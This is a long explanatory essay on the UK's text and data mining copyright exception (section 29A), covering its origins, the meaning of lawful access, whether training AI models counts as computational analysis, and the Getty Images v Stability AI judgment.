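# The UK copyright exception for text and data mining and its use in building research corpora for AI

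## What the exception says and why it was introduced

Section 29A of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* permits people to copy articles, books and other works for computer analysis without asking the copyright owner, so long as the analysis serves non-commercial research. It came into force on 1 June 2014, and researchers usually call it the text and data mining exception. Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data to find patterns, facts or trends. When the government drafted the provision, the leading users of TDM were biomedical researchers who searched journals for links between drugs, genes and diseases. AI developers have since taken an interest in the exception because they need corpora, which are collections of texts gathered and processed for computer analysis or model training. Scientific papers are an obvious source, and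 most of them are in copyright.

### Why mining a paper means copying it

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over certain acts. The Intellectual Property Office, the government agency responsible for copyright, lists them in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Copyright and Rights in Performances* (2014), which it laid before Parliament with the new rules. They include copying the work, performing it in public, issuing copies to the public and communicating it to the public, for instance over the internet. Copyright covers how a fact or an idea is expressed, but not the fact itself, as the Office's guidance leaflet for researchers, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), explains. If a chemist reports the melting point of a new compound, anyone may repeat the number, but copyright covers the paragraphs in which she reports it.

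A person can read a thousand papers and note down their findings without infringing copyright, but software that does the same job has to copy the papers first. Jisc's *Value and benefits of text mining*, a 2012 study by the body that supports digital technology in UK universities, describes the steps. A search tool retrieves papers that look relevant. The researcher converts them all to one format, which means making a new, annotated copy of each. Other software then picks out items such as chemical names and reactions, and the last stage is to look for patterns across the whole set.

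Text mining can suggest new uses for existing drugs. *Text mining, copyright and the benefits and barriers to innovation* (Reimer, 2012) describes immunologists who used software to find papers connecting the drug thalidomide with concepts from their field. They chose to focus on its ability to inhibit a chemical called Interleukin-12, then searched automatically for diseases that blocking Interleukin-12 might treat. The search found several diseases with no earlier link to thalidomide, including chronic hepatitis. The immunologists wanted only facts from the literature, but researchers need copies of the texts to extract facts this way.

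An exception permits an act that would otherwise infringe copyright. UK law already had one for research, in section 29 of the same Act, but it covers only "fair dealing", which the courts judge by asking how a fair-minded and honest person would have dealt with the work. This test may allow copying a limited extract but generally not a whole work, and text and data miners need to copy thousands of whole works.

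### Section 29A in plain words

Subsection (1) sets out the permission and most of its conditions. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it so that someone with lawful access can carry out "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". The analysis must be solely for research with a non-commercial purpose. The copy must also carry a sufficient acknowledgement, normally the author and title, unless this is impossible "for reasons of practicality or otherwise".

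Under subsection (2), transferring the copy to another person or using it for a different purpose infringes copyright unless the owner has authorised the transfer or use. This is slightly inconsistent with subsection (1), whose wording seems to allow one person to make a copy for another to analyse.

Under subsections (3) and (4), if somebody sells a copy, hires it out, or offers it for sale or hire, the law treats it as an infringing copy for the purposes of that dealing. If the dealing itself infringes copyright, the copy remains an infringing copy for all later purposes.

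Publishers sell access to journals under licences, many of which used to prohibit mining. Subsection (5) makes such a term unenforceable to the extent that it would prevent or restrict a copy that the section allows, but leaves the rest of the contract in force.

The section has no fair dealing test, so a researcher may copy whole works. It sets no fee, gives owners no way to opt out and does not limit the permission to universities. It does not define computational analysis, lawful access or a non-commercial purpose, and most of the difficulty in applying it to machine learning comes from those three phrases. The exception covers only the making of copies, so putting a copy online still requires the owner's permission.

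### The Hargreaves Review and the limit in EU law

In November 2010 the prime minister, David Cameron, asked Professor Ian Hargreaves to find out whether intellectual property law was holding back growth. In *Digital Opportunity*, Hargreaves (2011) concluded that it was, and that copyright was the worst part. He argued that copyright had come to regulate technologies it was never meant to cover. Mining is covered because the software has to make copies, even though those copies do not compete with normal sales of the work.

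Hargreaves's main illustration was a set of about 1,000 journal papers from the first half of the twentieth century. Doctors then deliberately infected tens of thousands of neurosyphilis patients with malaria, which cured some of them, and the papers record in detail how the malaria behaved. A research unit in Thailand wanted to make the papers generally available, but many of the journals had closed and it was often impossible to find out who held the rights. Even where an owner could be traced, Hargreaves wrote, mining the papers would need that owner's permission. The example supports reform in general better than it supports a mining exception, because the unit mainly wanted to put the papers online, which section 29A does not allow. He also cited a more relevant figure from the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, showing that 87% of the material in UK PubMed Central,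 the country's main database of medical papers, was closed to legal mining.

Hargreaves wanted the UK to create an exception for non-commercial mining at once and to bar contracts from overriding it. Meanwhile, he wanted the UK to press the European Union for an exception that also covered commercial mining.

The split between commercial and non-commercial research came from EU law, which then bound the UK. The 2001 directive on copyright in the information society gave member states a list of 20 optional exceptions. The closest fit for mining was Article 5(3)(a), which covers teaching and scientific research for non-commercial purposes only. The directive had already narrowed the UK's older research exception. From 31 October 2003, according to the museum guide *2003 Copyright Regulations*, fair dealing no longer covered commercial research. Any exception also had to pass the directive's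 "three-step test", which meant that it could apply only in certain special cases, could not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and could not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. When the government put section 29A before Parliament, the Intellectual Property Office gave Article 5(3)(a) as the reason for the non-commercial limit. Ministers therefore adopted the limit because of the directive, not because of a finding that commercial mining harms publishers. Hargreaves had thought the opposite.

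The government broadly accepted his recommendations in August 2011. It said that medical research by text mining should not be "in effect subject to veto by the owners of copyrights" where the researcher had obtained the reports lawfully, in a passage circulated on an open-science mailing list as *UK Government to introduce copyright exceptions for data and text mining* (2011). A consultation from December 2011 to March 2012 drew 469 responses. The Intellectual Property Office later told Parliament that the Commons Business, Innovation and Skills Committee had supported the copyright recommendations. But Research Professional News' *MPs miss data mining point says Wellcome* (2012) reported at the time that the committee had pointed to licensing by publishers as a way to make mining easier, and that the Wellcome Trust was disappointed.

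### What it cost to ask publishers one by one

Licensing was the real alternative to an exception, so the case for an exception depended heavily on how well licensing worked. The most quoted evidence came from the Wellcome Trust, and Jisc published it in full. The Trust used the hypothetical example of a researcher who wanted to mine papers on malaria. UK PubMed Central held 2,930 full-text articles published since 2000 with "malaria" in the title. Of these, 1,818 were open access and needed no further permission. The other 1,112 had appeared in 187 journals from 75 publishers. The Trust allowed an hour per journal to find an address, write, follow up and record the answer. Requesting permission would therefore take 187 hours and cost £3,399 in the time of a newly qualified researcher earning £30,000 a year.

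A real project would also want papers that mention malaria somewhere other than the title. That raised the total to 15,757 articles, of which 7,759 were not open access, spread over 1,024 journals. The cost of asking went up to £18,630, or 62.1% of a working year. (The government's impact assessment reprinted these sums with two slips, £3,999 for £3,399 and 13,757 articles for 15,757.)

These estimates are for an imaginary project and assume one hour per journal. The Trust counted journals because the database did not record publishers. In the smaller example, if a researcher could have written to the 75 publishers directly, this would have taken 75 hours at the same rate. But the estimates cover only the labour of asking and exclude fees, delays and refusals. Reimer also pointed out that UK PubMed Central held an unusually high share of open access papers, so the cost would be higher elsewhere.

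Max Haeussler, who wanted to mine journals for biological research, kept a log of his requests to publishers for permission. By March 2012 he had contacted 26 publishers and 13 had not replied, according to the Cambridge blog post *Textmining Update* (2012). About five had given a fairly simple answer that granted some or all of what he wanted, and several had taken two years or more. A later version of the log, hosted by the University of California, Santa Cruz, lists 28 publishers that eventually agreed and 15 that did not. Oxford University Press agreed within the month. Haeussler first contacted Elsevier, the largest publisher on the list, in October 2009, and it agreed in December 2011. Taylor and Francis took from February 2012 to August 2016. The log is better evidence of delay and silence than of hostility, since only one entry, for the American Society of Hematology, quotes an outright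 refusal, and most of the other failures are marked "No reply" or simply "No".

It also shows how hard it was for researchers to know whether they needed permission. Wiley's website terms prohibited users from downloading a whole issue of a journal, while its licence with the University of California's libraries expressly allowed data mining. Jisc heard of a researcher who experimented with mining without realising that it might be forbidden, and the provider cut off the whole institution's access to a set of journals for a week.

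The Publishing Research Consortium, an industry group, had surveyed journal publishers, and UKSG's *Digging for the unknown know* (2012) summarised the results from a conference session. Some 77% of respondents received mining requests, but only 21% received more than ten a year. Of those that received requests, 32%, mostly open access publishers, gave permission without restrictions, and the rest decided case by case. LSE's *The right to read is the right to mine*, written by a supporter of the exception, cited a result from the same study that was less favourable to publishers, only 35% of whom said they granted permission in most or all cases.

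Jisc's interviews suggest that researchers made few requests because they had given up on asking and kept to open access papers or to publishers they already knew. I find no reason in the survey to reject this explanation, though few requests might also mean little demand, which is how a publisher would be inclined to read the survey.

A later survey has the same ambiguity. Knowledgespeak's *Results of Publishers Licensing Society survey of text and data mining activity* reported that 111 publishers received a total of 91 requests in 2014, and that none noticed a significant change after the exception was introduced. Researchers who rely on an exception don't need to send a request, so the count is weak evidence of how many were mining.

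### The impact assessment

The government set out its economic case in the Intellectual Property Office's *Exception for copying of works for use by text and data analytics* (2012), which it republished with updated commentary in 2014. The Office compared doing nothing with creating an exception for non-commercial research, and chose the exception. It entered £0 for all costs and benefits over ten years because it had too little data to estimate them. The consultation had received no evidence on the level of mining fees or the exact number of licences that publishers granted each year.

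In place of an estimate the Office offered illustrations. The largest came from Jisc and runs as follows:

- An academic takes 31 minutes to read a paper in order to summarise it and 5 minutes to read an automated summary, a saving of 26 minutes.
- On a salary of £48,000 for 1,650 hours a year, 26 minutes are worth £12.61.
- At 204 papers a year the saving is £2,572 per academic, and for 144,000 academics it is over £370 million.

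The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions favour a high figure. The calculation assumes that every academic in every discipline reads as much as a scientist does and would replace each paper with a summary. Jisc conceded that reading a summary is not the same as reading the full text. To isolate the effect of the exception, the Office noted that only 17% of the 2.4 million abstracts in PubMed Central carried a licence for mining, and multiplied £370 million by the remaining 83% to get about £300 million. This assumes that a biomedical database is typical of all research and that the exception would allow mining of every paper without such a licence, although the Office stressed elsewhere in the same document that researchers would gain no right to mine works they could not already access.

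In a third, more modest illustration, the Office assumed that mining would make academics 2% more productive, equivalent to about 45 minutes a week each, and valued that time at between £123.5 million and £156.8 million a year. It called 2% very conservative, citing studies of how computers and broadband had benefited firms, but it had no measurement of the effect of mining itself.

The exception's possible drawbacks were lost licence income, extra server capacity, legal costs and a weaker incentive for publishers to develop their own mining tools. The Office expected these to be small because publishers would keep the commercial market. It also noted that any fee a researcher saved was a fee a publisher lost, so the two would cancel out in a national total. The open access publisher PLoS, which already allowed anyone to mine its papers, had reported no trouble with server load.

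The case also relied on the Office's assumptions that no voluntary licensing scheme would appear quickly enough to solve the problem and that publishers could go on selling enhanced services. The Office further assumed that researchers would not use the exception to develop substitutes for the originals or "an enduring archive" of them. That last assumption looks less safe now that a research group may want to keep a million papers for years and train successive models on them.

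Transaction costs were a better argument for section 29A than the numbers, which never proved the case. If getting permission for a single topic takes most of a year, some research will not happen, whatever it is worth.

### From draft to law

The government published draft legislation in June 2013 and invited comments on the wording, but not on the policy. More than 140 organisations and individuals responded on this and the other copyright exceptions in the package. The Intellectual Property Office's *Technical Review of Draft Legislation on Copyright Exceptions* records the changes. The Office replaced "electronic analysis" with "computational analysis" after some respondents found the original term too tied to one technology. It also removed the word "permanently" from a restriction on transferred copies, and changed the heading to make clear that a researcher may make several copies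 of the same document.

The Office rejected other requests. It declined to define non-commercial research, reasoning that the phrase had long been in copyright law without causing trouble. It refused to add the word "scientific" because researchers might have thought the exception covered only academic papers or only science and engineering. It kept the term "lawful access" rather than changing it to "lawful use", as had been proposed. It saw no need for a rule about the results of mining because it expected them to be factual and so outside copyright. That is a safe expectation for a table of gene names, but a trained model that can reproduce passages from its sources is a harder case, which the review did not discuss.

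Ministers made the *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations 2014* on 19 May 2014, after both Houses of Parliament had approved them. The power to make them came from the European Communities Act 1972, the statute that gave EU law effect in the UK. Regulation 3 inserted section 29A into the 1988 Act, along with a parallel rule for recordings of performances that has no acknowledgement condition. The Office promised to review the changes by April 2019 and judge how far the expected benefits had materialised. That would be hard to do for this exception, because the Office had entered its expected benefits as zero.

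### An invented project

The following project is invented, but each part resembles something that research groups do. A team at a UK university wants to build a corpus of 1,000,000 scientific papers and train a language model on it. The university subscribes to the journals that published 600,000 of them. Another 300,000 are under open licences, such as Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY), which let anyone copy and share a work on stated terms. The last 100,000 are free to read online but have no licence.

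The team has a partner at a German university that wants to work on the same files. A company pays for one of its doctoral students. At the end, the team hopes to publish both the trained model and the corpus, so that others can check and extend the work. Before it downloads anything, it has to put these questions to the university's lawyers:

- Does it have lawful access to all three groups of papers, including the 100,000 without a licence?
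- Is training a model a "computational analysis"?
- Does the company's money make the purpose commercial, and does it matter if businesses later use the published model?
- How long may the team keep its copies, and how should it acknowledge a million papers?
- May it send the corpus to the German partner or publish it? If the model has memorised parts of some papers, does publishing the model raise the same problem?
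- What if a subscription contract forbids mining, or a publisher's website blocks bulk downloads? Does the database right, a separate right that protects investment in assembling a collection, stand in the way?
- Which country's law governs the copying that the partner does in Germany?

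## Lawful access: which papers may be copied

The hypothetical team first needs to know whether it has lawful access to its million papers. Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* requires both the person who makes the copy and the person who carries out the analysis to have lawful access. In a small research group, they are usually the same person. The Act does not define "lawful access". Officials have explained the term several times since 2012, but their explanations do not bind courts, and they cover ordinary journal subscriptions better than a corpus gathered from across the internet.

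### What counts as access

The government's working definition of lawful access is "the legal right to access a copyright work to read it", as the Intellectual Property Office (IPO) put it in its 2014 leaflet for researchers. The IPO's examples were a paid subscription to a journal or database, and material under an open licence. It applies the same test in its current online guidance. When it defended the phrase "lawful access" against critics of the draft law, the IPO explained that a researcher needs "legitimate access" under UK law and under the relevant terms of any contract. It added that nobody need have paid for the material.

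A researcher who can open an article through the university library has lawful access to it, even if the publisher has never agreed to copying for analysis. The exception in section 29A makes that agreement unnecessary, and treating it as a condition of lawful access would defeat the exception's purpose.

Section 29A doesn't require the researcher to own a copy of the work. Another exception from 2014, later quashed by the High Court, let people make personal copies of music, books and films, but only from a copy "lawfully acquired on a permanent basis", which excluded rented ones. Section 29A has no such wording, so a borrowed book or a database that the university rents by the year should be enough. It doesn't require digital access either, so a team could probably scan bound volumes from the library's shelves, although officials seem to have had electronic journals in mind.

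The exception does not give anyone access to papers behind a paywall. *Modernising Copyright*, a UK Government policy paper of December 2012, stated that publishers could continue to charge extra for higher volumes of access.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) explains that the lawful access condition exists so that owners can take mining into account when they set the terms and price of access. Copyright scholars have criticised the condition for much the same reason, since a university that can't afford a journal can't mine it, and a publisher that dislikes mining can raise the price or refuse to sell.

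### Subscriptions, current and lapsed

A current university subscription is the easiest case, but the team still has to check what it covers. The library may have access to a journal only from 1997 onwards, or the licence may cover staff and students but not visitors. Section 29A does not override terms like these, which determine who has access and to what. The University of Stirling's *Copyright* guide, for instance, includes a note for projects with outside collaborators who cannot access Stirling's subscriptions.

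If the university cancels its subscription to a journal after the team has downloaded the papers, the team can't rely on that subscription to download more, because the Act refers to a person who "has" lawful access, in the present tense. The team may still have lawful access if the licence preserves access to the years the library has already paid for, as some do, or if the library has the journal in print.

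The law is less clear about the copies already on the team's server. The team can argue that it made them lawfully, for analysis by people with access, and that nothing in section 29A requires it to delete them. The publisher can reply that subsection (2) forbids using a copy for any purpose except the one in subsection (1), which is analysis by a person with lawful access. The Office's 2014 leaflet supports the publisher, because it states that only people with lawful access to the original material may use the copies.

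The UK Government's March 2026 report explains that developers may make further copies when they prepare texts for training and again during training. Whoever makes each new copy must have lawful access at that moment. On balance, the publisher's reading fits the wording better, and a team that expects to train models for several years should find out before it starts whether its access will continue after a cancellation.

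### Open-access papers and papers that are only free to read

The Office told researchers in 2014 that they could mine any work available through open access, whether by the "gold" route, where the publisher makes the article free, or the "green" route, where the author deposits a version in a repository. LSE's *Text and data mining (TDM) guidance* also treats open access as lawful access. The team hardly needs the exception for a paper under CC BY, since the licence already lets anyone copy it. The exception matters more for repository manuscripts that anyone may read but that have no reuse licence.

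Law firms describe lawful access in ways that would treat a PDF differently if it is free to read but has no stated licence. DLA Piper (2026) gives "a licence or permission in the terms and conditions" as an example of lawful access, and a paper on a learned society's website may have neither. Bristows warns AI developers in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) that they cannot scrape whatever they like. In theory, the firm says, they must get permission from each owner or check the terms on which each dataset is available. Stevens & Bolton takes a more permissive view in *Fair dealing v fair use*, saying that a work must usually be either publicly available or under a relevant licence.

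The generous reading has more support. In 2012 the government proposed an exception for people with a right of access "whether under a licence or otherwise", and the words "or otherwise" would be redundant if only a licence counted. During the review of the draft, some respondents asked for a distinction between licensed and unlicensed access, and the Office did not add one. A person also does not normally need a licence to read a web page, because a separate exception, section 28A of the Act, permits the temporary copies that a browser makes to display it.

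The March 2026 report also gives works "made freely available on the internet" as an example of lawful access, although it does so while describing a possible new exception. The EU's 2019 copyright directive expressly includes free online content in lawful access, but the UK never adopted it. A free-to-read paper therefore probably qualifies without a licence if the copyright owner put it online or allowed someone else to do so. The law firms' caution about indiscriminate scraping is reasonable, because people who scrape this way do not know who put each file online.

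### Pirate libraries and unauthorised reposts

Pirate libraries such as Sci-Hub distribute papers without the publishers' permission. A researcher who can get a paper only through one of them does not have "lawful access" to it under any official interpretation of that term, and so cannot rely on section 29A to copy it.

The position is less clear when a researcher's university subscribes to a paper but she uses a pirate copy because it is quicker to download. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* requires lawful access "to the work", which she has through her library, and does not add that she must copy from a lawful source. The exception for personal copies did contain such a requirement, so the drafters of the 2014 changes knew how to write one. The parallel rule for performances refers to lawful access to "the recording" instead of "the work", but this proves little, since a recording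 can also circulate in pirated copies.

I doubt that a court would accept her argument. The government has consistently described the exception as a way to use access that a researcher already has. In its updated impact assessment, the UK Government (2014) aimed the exception at cases where the user already had access and where "the works have been provided to the user", which suggests that the publisher, or someone acting with its consent, supplied them. The researcher can avoid the problem by downloading the paper again through her library.

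A team that downloads a ready-made dataset needs lawful access to each work in it, and finding the dataset on a public website does not provide that access. The team may not know which works the dataset contains. The March 2026 report describes the Pile, a collection that combined many online datasets to train language models. It included Books3, a set of pirated books that is no longer available.

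Unauthorised reposts are harder to spot than pirate libraries. An author may have signed her copyright over to a publisher and then put the published PDF on her own website, where it looks like an authorised copy. If the paper is under CC BY, anyone may repost it on the licence's terms. If the university subscribes to the journal, the team should download the publisher's version. The remaining difficulty is with papers that the team can reach only through a repost.

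The team has a weak case for claiming lawful access to papers uploaded without the owner's permission. The owner never made them free to read, and UK law generally treats unlicensed copying as infringement even when the copier believed in good faith that the source was authorised. Singapore's exception, by contrast, protects a user who did not know that a copy was infringing. The March 2026 report suggests that a new UK exception could clarify that lawful access excludes "copies uploaded to the internet without permission". This would be useful because section 29A does not mention such copies.

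### Access for reading but not for mining

Some websites let anyone read their papers, but their terms of use forbid mining. According to the Office's leaflet, a provider that licenses a researcher to read a document must also let her copy it for mining if her research is non-commercial. Under subsection (5), a term that prevents such copying is unenforceable.

But a website owner could admit only people who agree not to mine, instead of banning mining. A miner would then have broken a condition of access, and the owner could argue that the miner never had lawful access. The Office's explanation gives this argument some support, because it made legitimate access depend partly on "relevant contract terms".

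This disagreement came up in the government's consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and received 11,520 responses. In its March 2026 report, the government said that some respondents found the term lawful access "ambiguous". Some in the research sector feared that cautious interpretations would unduly restrict access and hinder their work. Many rights holders thought the term was clear and wanted a narrow reading. They said it plainly excluded pirated material, and argued that access licensed for one purpose, such as listening to music on a streaming service, should not extend to mining. The respondents were discussing a proposed exception, but section 29A uses the same phrase. The government did not say how many respondents held each view or choose between them.

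The rights holders' best argument is that the condition is meant to let owners set a price for mining. A streaming service charges subscribers a monthly fee to listen, and it doesn't give them files to keep. If the fee also entitled them to copy the whole catalogue for analysis, the service might have to charge every listener for something very few of them want. The government's 2014 description of works "provided to the user" fits this argument too, because a listener gets a performance of the song and not a copy to work on. The Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright exceptions (for various purposes) Post Implementation Review* (2020) repeated that description.

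The researchers' best argument is that section 29A already has a test of purpose, and it concerns the purpose of the research. Nothing in the wording adds a second test that asks why the owner granted access. If a publisher could bring back its old contractual ban on mining by calling it a condition of access, subsection (5) would have almost no effect. The BioIndustry Association, which represents UK life sciences companies, told the consultation that once someone has lawfully acquired information, the right to analyse it should be the same for a human reader and a machine. (It was arguing for wider rights than section 29A gives, but the reasoning applies here as well.)

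For scientific papers, I think the researchers have the stronger case. A journal's website delivers the full text to the reader's computer, and the Office has told researchers that they may mine whatever they have the right to read. The streaming example better supports the rights holders, but few research papers are delivered that way. Limits on who may enter a site, or on how much they may take, are a separate matter and can still restrict access.

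Universities may nevertheless advise more caution than the law requires. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* guidance, for example, tells researchers to respect vendors' contracts, including terms that limit use in generative AI software. A court might well find some of those terms unenforceable against non-commercial research, but a library that depends on the vendor for subscriptions has other reasons to avoid a dispute.

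### The team's million papers

The 600,000 subscription papers qualify for as long as the university has access to them, provided that its licence covers the years they were published and everyone who copies or analyses them is an authorised user. The doctoral student funded by a company will normally be an authorised user because she is enrolled at the university. The German partner will not be, so it needs its own subscription.

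The 300,000 papers under open licences also qualify. The partner can reach these without help from the team.

For the 100,000 papers that are free to read but have no licence, the team has to check who posted each one. Papers on a publisher's own website, or in a repository with the publisher's agreement, probably qualify. If a paper is on a personal page or a file-sharing site, the team should look for an authorised version to download instead. If it can't find one, it should leave the paper out or ask the owner. It should also record where and when it downloaded each file, because websites change and it may later have to show that the source was authorised.

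## Computational analysis: whether it includes training a model

Section 29A permits copies only for "computational analysis", a phrase the Act does not define. Using software to count how often a gene appears in a set of journals plainly qualifies. Training a language model is a harder case. The software adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts text well, and the finished model can generate text. No UK court is known to have decided whether this is computational analysis. The hypothetical team also needs to know whether its finished model might be a copy of the papers, because section 29A does not allow anyone to publish copies.

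### One paper's path through the pipeline

Suppose the team downloads a chemistry paper to a server from a journal to which the university subscribes. This copies the whole paper, since copying under section 17 of the Act includes storing a work electronically. Section 29A covers the copy if the team wants it for computational analysis. If a student keeps a second PDF to read, that copy needs a different justification because it isn't for computational analysis.

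Next, a program strips out page numbers and running headers and saves the words as plain text. The text file is another copy, made only to prepare for the analysis. Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç (2024), in *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models*, point out that changing collected material can amount to an "adaptation", which the copyright owner also controls. In UK law, cleaning up a text probably isn't an adaptation, but translating it is. A team that machine-translated German papers into English before training would therefore have a weaker claim to the exception, because section 29A mentions only copies.

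The program then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number. The paper becomes a list of perhaps 8,000 numbers. The list is still a copy, because a computer can usually turn it back into the original text. The only reason to make this copy is to let a computer process the paper.

During training, the computer repeatedly loads batches of these numbers into its processors' memory. The model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each batch stays in memory only briefly, but even transient copies count as copies under the Act. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an already trained model, usually with a smaller set of texts. If this process is computational analysis, section 29A can cover both the copies in memory and the earlier ones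 the team made in preparation. If it isn't, and the team had no other analysis in mind, none of the copies qualify.

Some systems also search papers when a user asks a question. The developer copies the papers once to split them into passages and build an index, and the system then copies the most relevant passages into the model's input for each query. These copies serve computational analysis if a researcher is using the system to compare results across thousands of papers, but not if the system mainly finds passages for people to read.

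Finally, the model produces an answer, which may only repeat a fact, such as the melting point of a compound, but if it prints two paragraphs of the paper, it makes a new copy. Copying infringes only if it takes the whole or a substantial part of a work, as UKSC Blog's *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd* explains, but a substantial part can be short. In the Infopaq case of 2009, the EU's highest court held that 11 words could be enough if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. Section 29A doesn't cover this copy, because the system prints the paragraphs for someone to read. Rosati (2024), in *Infringing AI*, likewise argues that the UK and EU mining exceptions allow copying for mining but not later acts such as generating outputs that reproduce a work.

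### The argument that training is analysis

In *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, Stober and Dornis (2025) argue that the European mining exception does not cover the training of generative models, meaning models that produce new text, images or music, though they report that the prevailing view in Europe is that it does. The UK exception, section 29A, has its own wording, so neither view settles its meaning, but much of the disagreement applies to it too.

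Supporters of a broad reading can point to the words "anything recorded in the work", since a paper records its author's wording as well as her findings, and training software examines both. Opponents can answer that the government created the exception to free facts from copyright, while a generative model also learns how authors express themselves, which copyright protects. Their account of the history is fair, but their reading is hard to reconcile with the word "anything". For example, nothing in the wording excludes a linguist who measures sentence length in modern novels, even though she is studying expression.

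Supporters then argue that looking for patterns in texts is analysis, even if the software records the patterns as weights. The UK Government's March 2026 report described training in similar terms, saying that models learn from the information in works by "translating it into statistical representations of the world". The Act doesn't say what form the result of an analysis must take. One might object that it should be a finding somebody can understand, and nobody can read a billion weights. But researchers have long fitted statistical models whose coefficients mean little on their own, and few people would deny that this is analysis.

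The purpose of the copying is a more serious difficulty. Section 29A depends on why somebody made the copy, and a developer who wants a machine that writes has arguably copied the papers to build a product, with analysis only as a means. Supporters can reply that the analysis has to serve research, and that building and testing a model is a normal way to do research in machine learning. That reply is stronger for a team studying how models learn chemistry from text than for a team that already knows how to build a chatbot and simply wants one. Rosati reads the EU's AI Act as treating mining as "a step in the development and offering of AI models". Her reading gives each side some support, because it means that training can involve mining but that permission to mine does not extend to everything the developer does next.

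Opponents can also argue that Parliament was not thinking of large language models in 2014. UK courts generally treat a statute as "always speaking", which means they apply its words to technology that arrived later. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), for example, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith in the High Court applied rules from 1988 to copies stored in the cloud. But she also quoted Lord Wilberforce's warning that courts should be much less willing to extend a law to something "different in kind or dimension" from its original subject. Covering classifiers requires no extension of the law, because text miners were already training them before 2014. A model that can write a passable review article is a bigger change, as the owners of existing review articles would argue.

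Finally, supporters can point out that the government put AI training under the heading of data mining. Two of the four options in its 2024 consultation were data mining exceptions meant to let developers train models. This is weak evidence, because ministers can't change the meaning of a 2014 provision by the label they choose ten years later. Copyright owners have also told the government in consultations that the existing exception does not cover AI.

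Overall, the wording supports treating training as computational analysis. The hypothetical team can reasonably rely on section 29A when it copies papers to train a model for its own research, if it meets the other conditions. The risk is greater for a generative model than for other models, and would grow if the team's real aim were to supply a writing tool.

Martin Kretschmer, director of the University of Glasgow's copyright research centre (CREATe), and his co-authors also wrote in their 2024 article that exceptions for research or mining "might not cover all the activities" of machine learning developers. The article, which is mainly about EU law, follows the life cycle of models from data collection onwards through three case studies: research on short-term letting markets, large language models, and image moderation.

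*Copyright and AI* (2025), CREATe's response to the UK consultation, proposes that section 29A should cover all research until a product enters the market, when duties to license and to disclose sources would begin. The proposal would make little sense if training could never count as analysis, which suggests that CREATe thinks the exception already covers some training, although this is an inference from a proposal for reform.

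### Four kinds of system

The exception is more likely to cover a classifier than most other systems the team might build. Suppose the classifier sorts papers by whether they report a clinical trial. The team labels a few thousand papers, trains the classifier on them and runs it on the rest. The output is a label for each paper, which reproduces none of the text and can't replace the paper for a reader. Both the training and the sorting look like computational analysis on any sensible reading.

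A fact-extraction tool is closest to what the government intended in 2014. It might process a million papers to produce a table of compounds and melting points. The team may copy the papers to make the table, and copyright does not protect the individual facts in it. However, developers often also store the sentence each fact came from so that a person can check it. The table then contains extracts from the papers, and some of these will be original enough for copyright to protect. The team can avoid this by storing a page reference instead, or it can rely on the separate quotation exception where its conditions are met.

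The exception may cover a team's training of a generative model but not the model's responses to prompts. An original summary of a paper's findings should raise few copyright problems, since it uses the facts but not the paper's wording. Reproducing a passage requires permission or another exception.

A retrieval system that shows passages has the weakest claim. The team can argue that it copied the papers to analyse them, and building the index does involve computation. But if people use the system to read the passages, it serves as a library or search engine, a purpose that subsection (2) rules out. A private tool that sends short extracts to researchers at the same university, who can all open the papers anyway, is easier to defend than a public website. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that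 Google could be liable for infringing responses from its Gemini system. The opinion does not bind UK courts, but it also concerns a system that shows users protected text.

### When the temporary-copies exception could help

If a court decided that training was not computational analysis, the team might rely on section 28A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which allows some temporary copies. The copy must be transient or incidental and an essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose must be to enable a lawful use of the work or the work's transmission in a network, and it must have no independent economic significance. The section does not apply to computer programs or databases.

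These conditions suit a program that opens an article in memory, counts certain terms and automatically deletes the text a moment later, but not a corpus stored on a server for three years.

Section 28A might cover the copies held in a processor's memory during training, since they disappear as the next batch arrives. But the team would still have to show that training is a "lawful use", which is close to the question it was trying to avoid. A copyright owner could also argue that copies used to build a valuable model have economic significance of their own. Section 28A isn't limited to non-commercial use, so it may matter more to businesses than to the team, but it can't cover a whole training pipeline that depends on stored files.

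### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images licenses photographs and other pictures. Stability AI, an English company, distributes Stable Diffusion, a model that creates images from written prompts. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of pictures from its websites and used them for training without consent. This could have been the first full UK trial of whether training infringes copyright, but Getty dropped that claim shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty also dropped its complaint about the images that users generated, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, and it dropped its database right claim along with the other two.

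Getty's remaining argument was about imports. Under section 27(3) of the Act, an article imported into the UK is an "infringing copy" if making it there would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article because the training had involved copying Getty's pictures and people in the UK had downloaded the weights. It did not argue that the weights contained the pictures.

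On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument but accepted two parts of it. She held that an "article" can be intangible, contrary to Stability's position, because authors would otherwise be unprotected when people deal in electronic copies. She also found that downloading the weights to a computer in the UK counted as importing them.

But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and so must have contained the work at some point. She relied on Sony v Ball, a 2004 case about games consoles, in which the judge treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second it held a game's data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's pictures, even briefly. The computers that trained the model had stored copies, but the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training.

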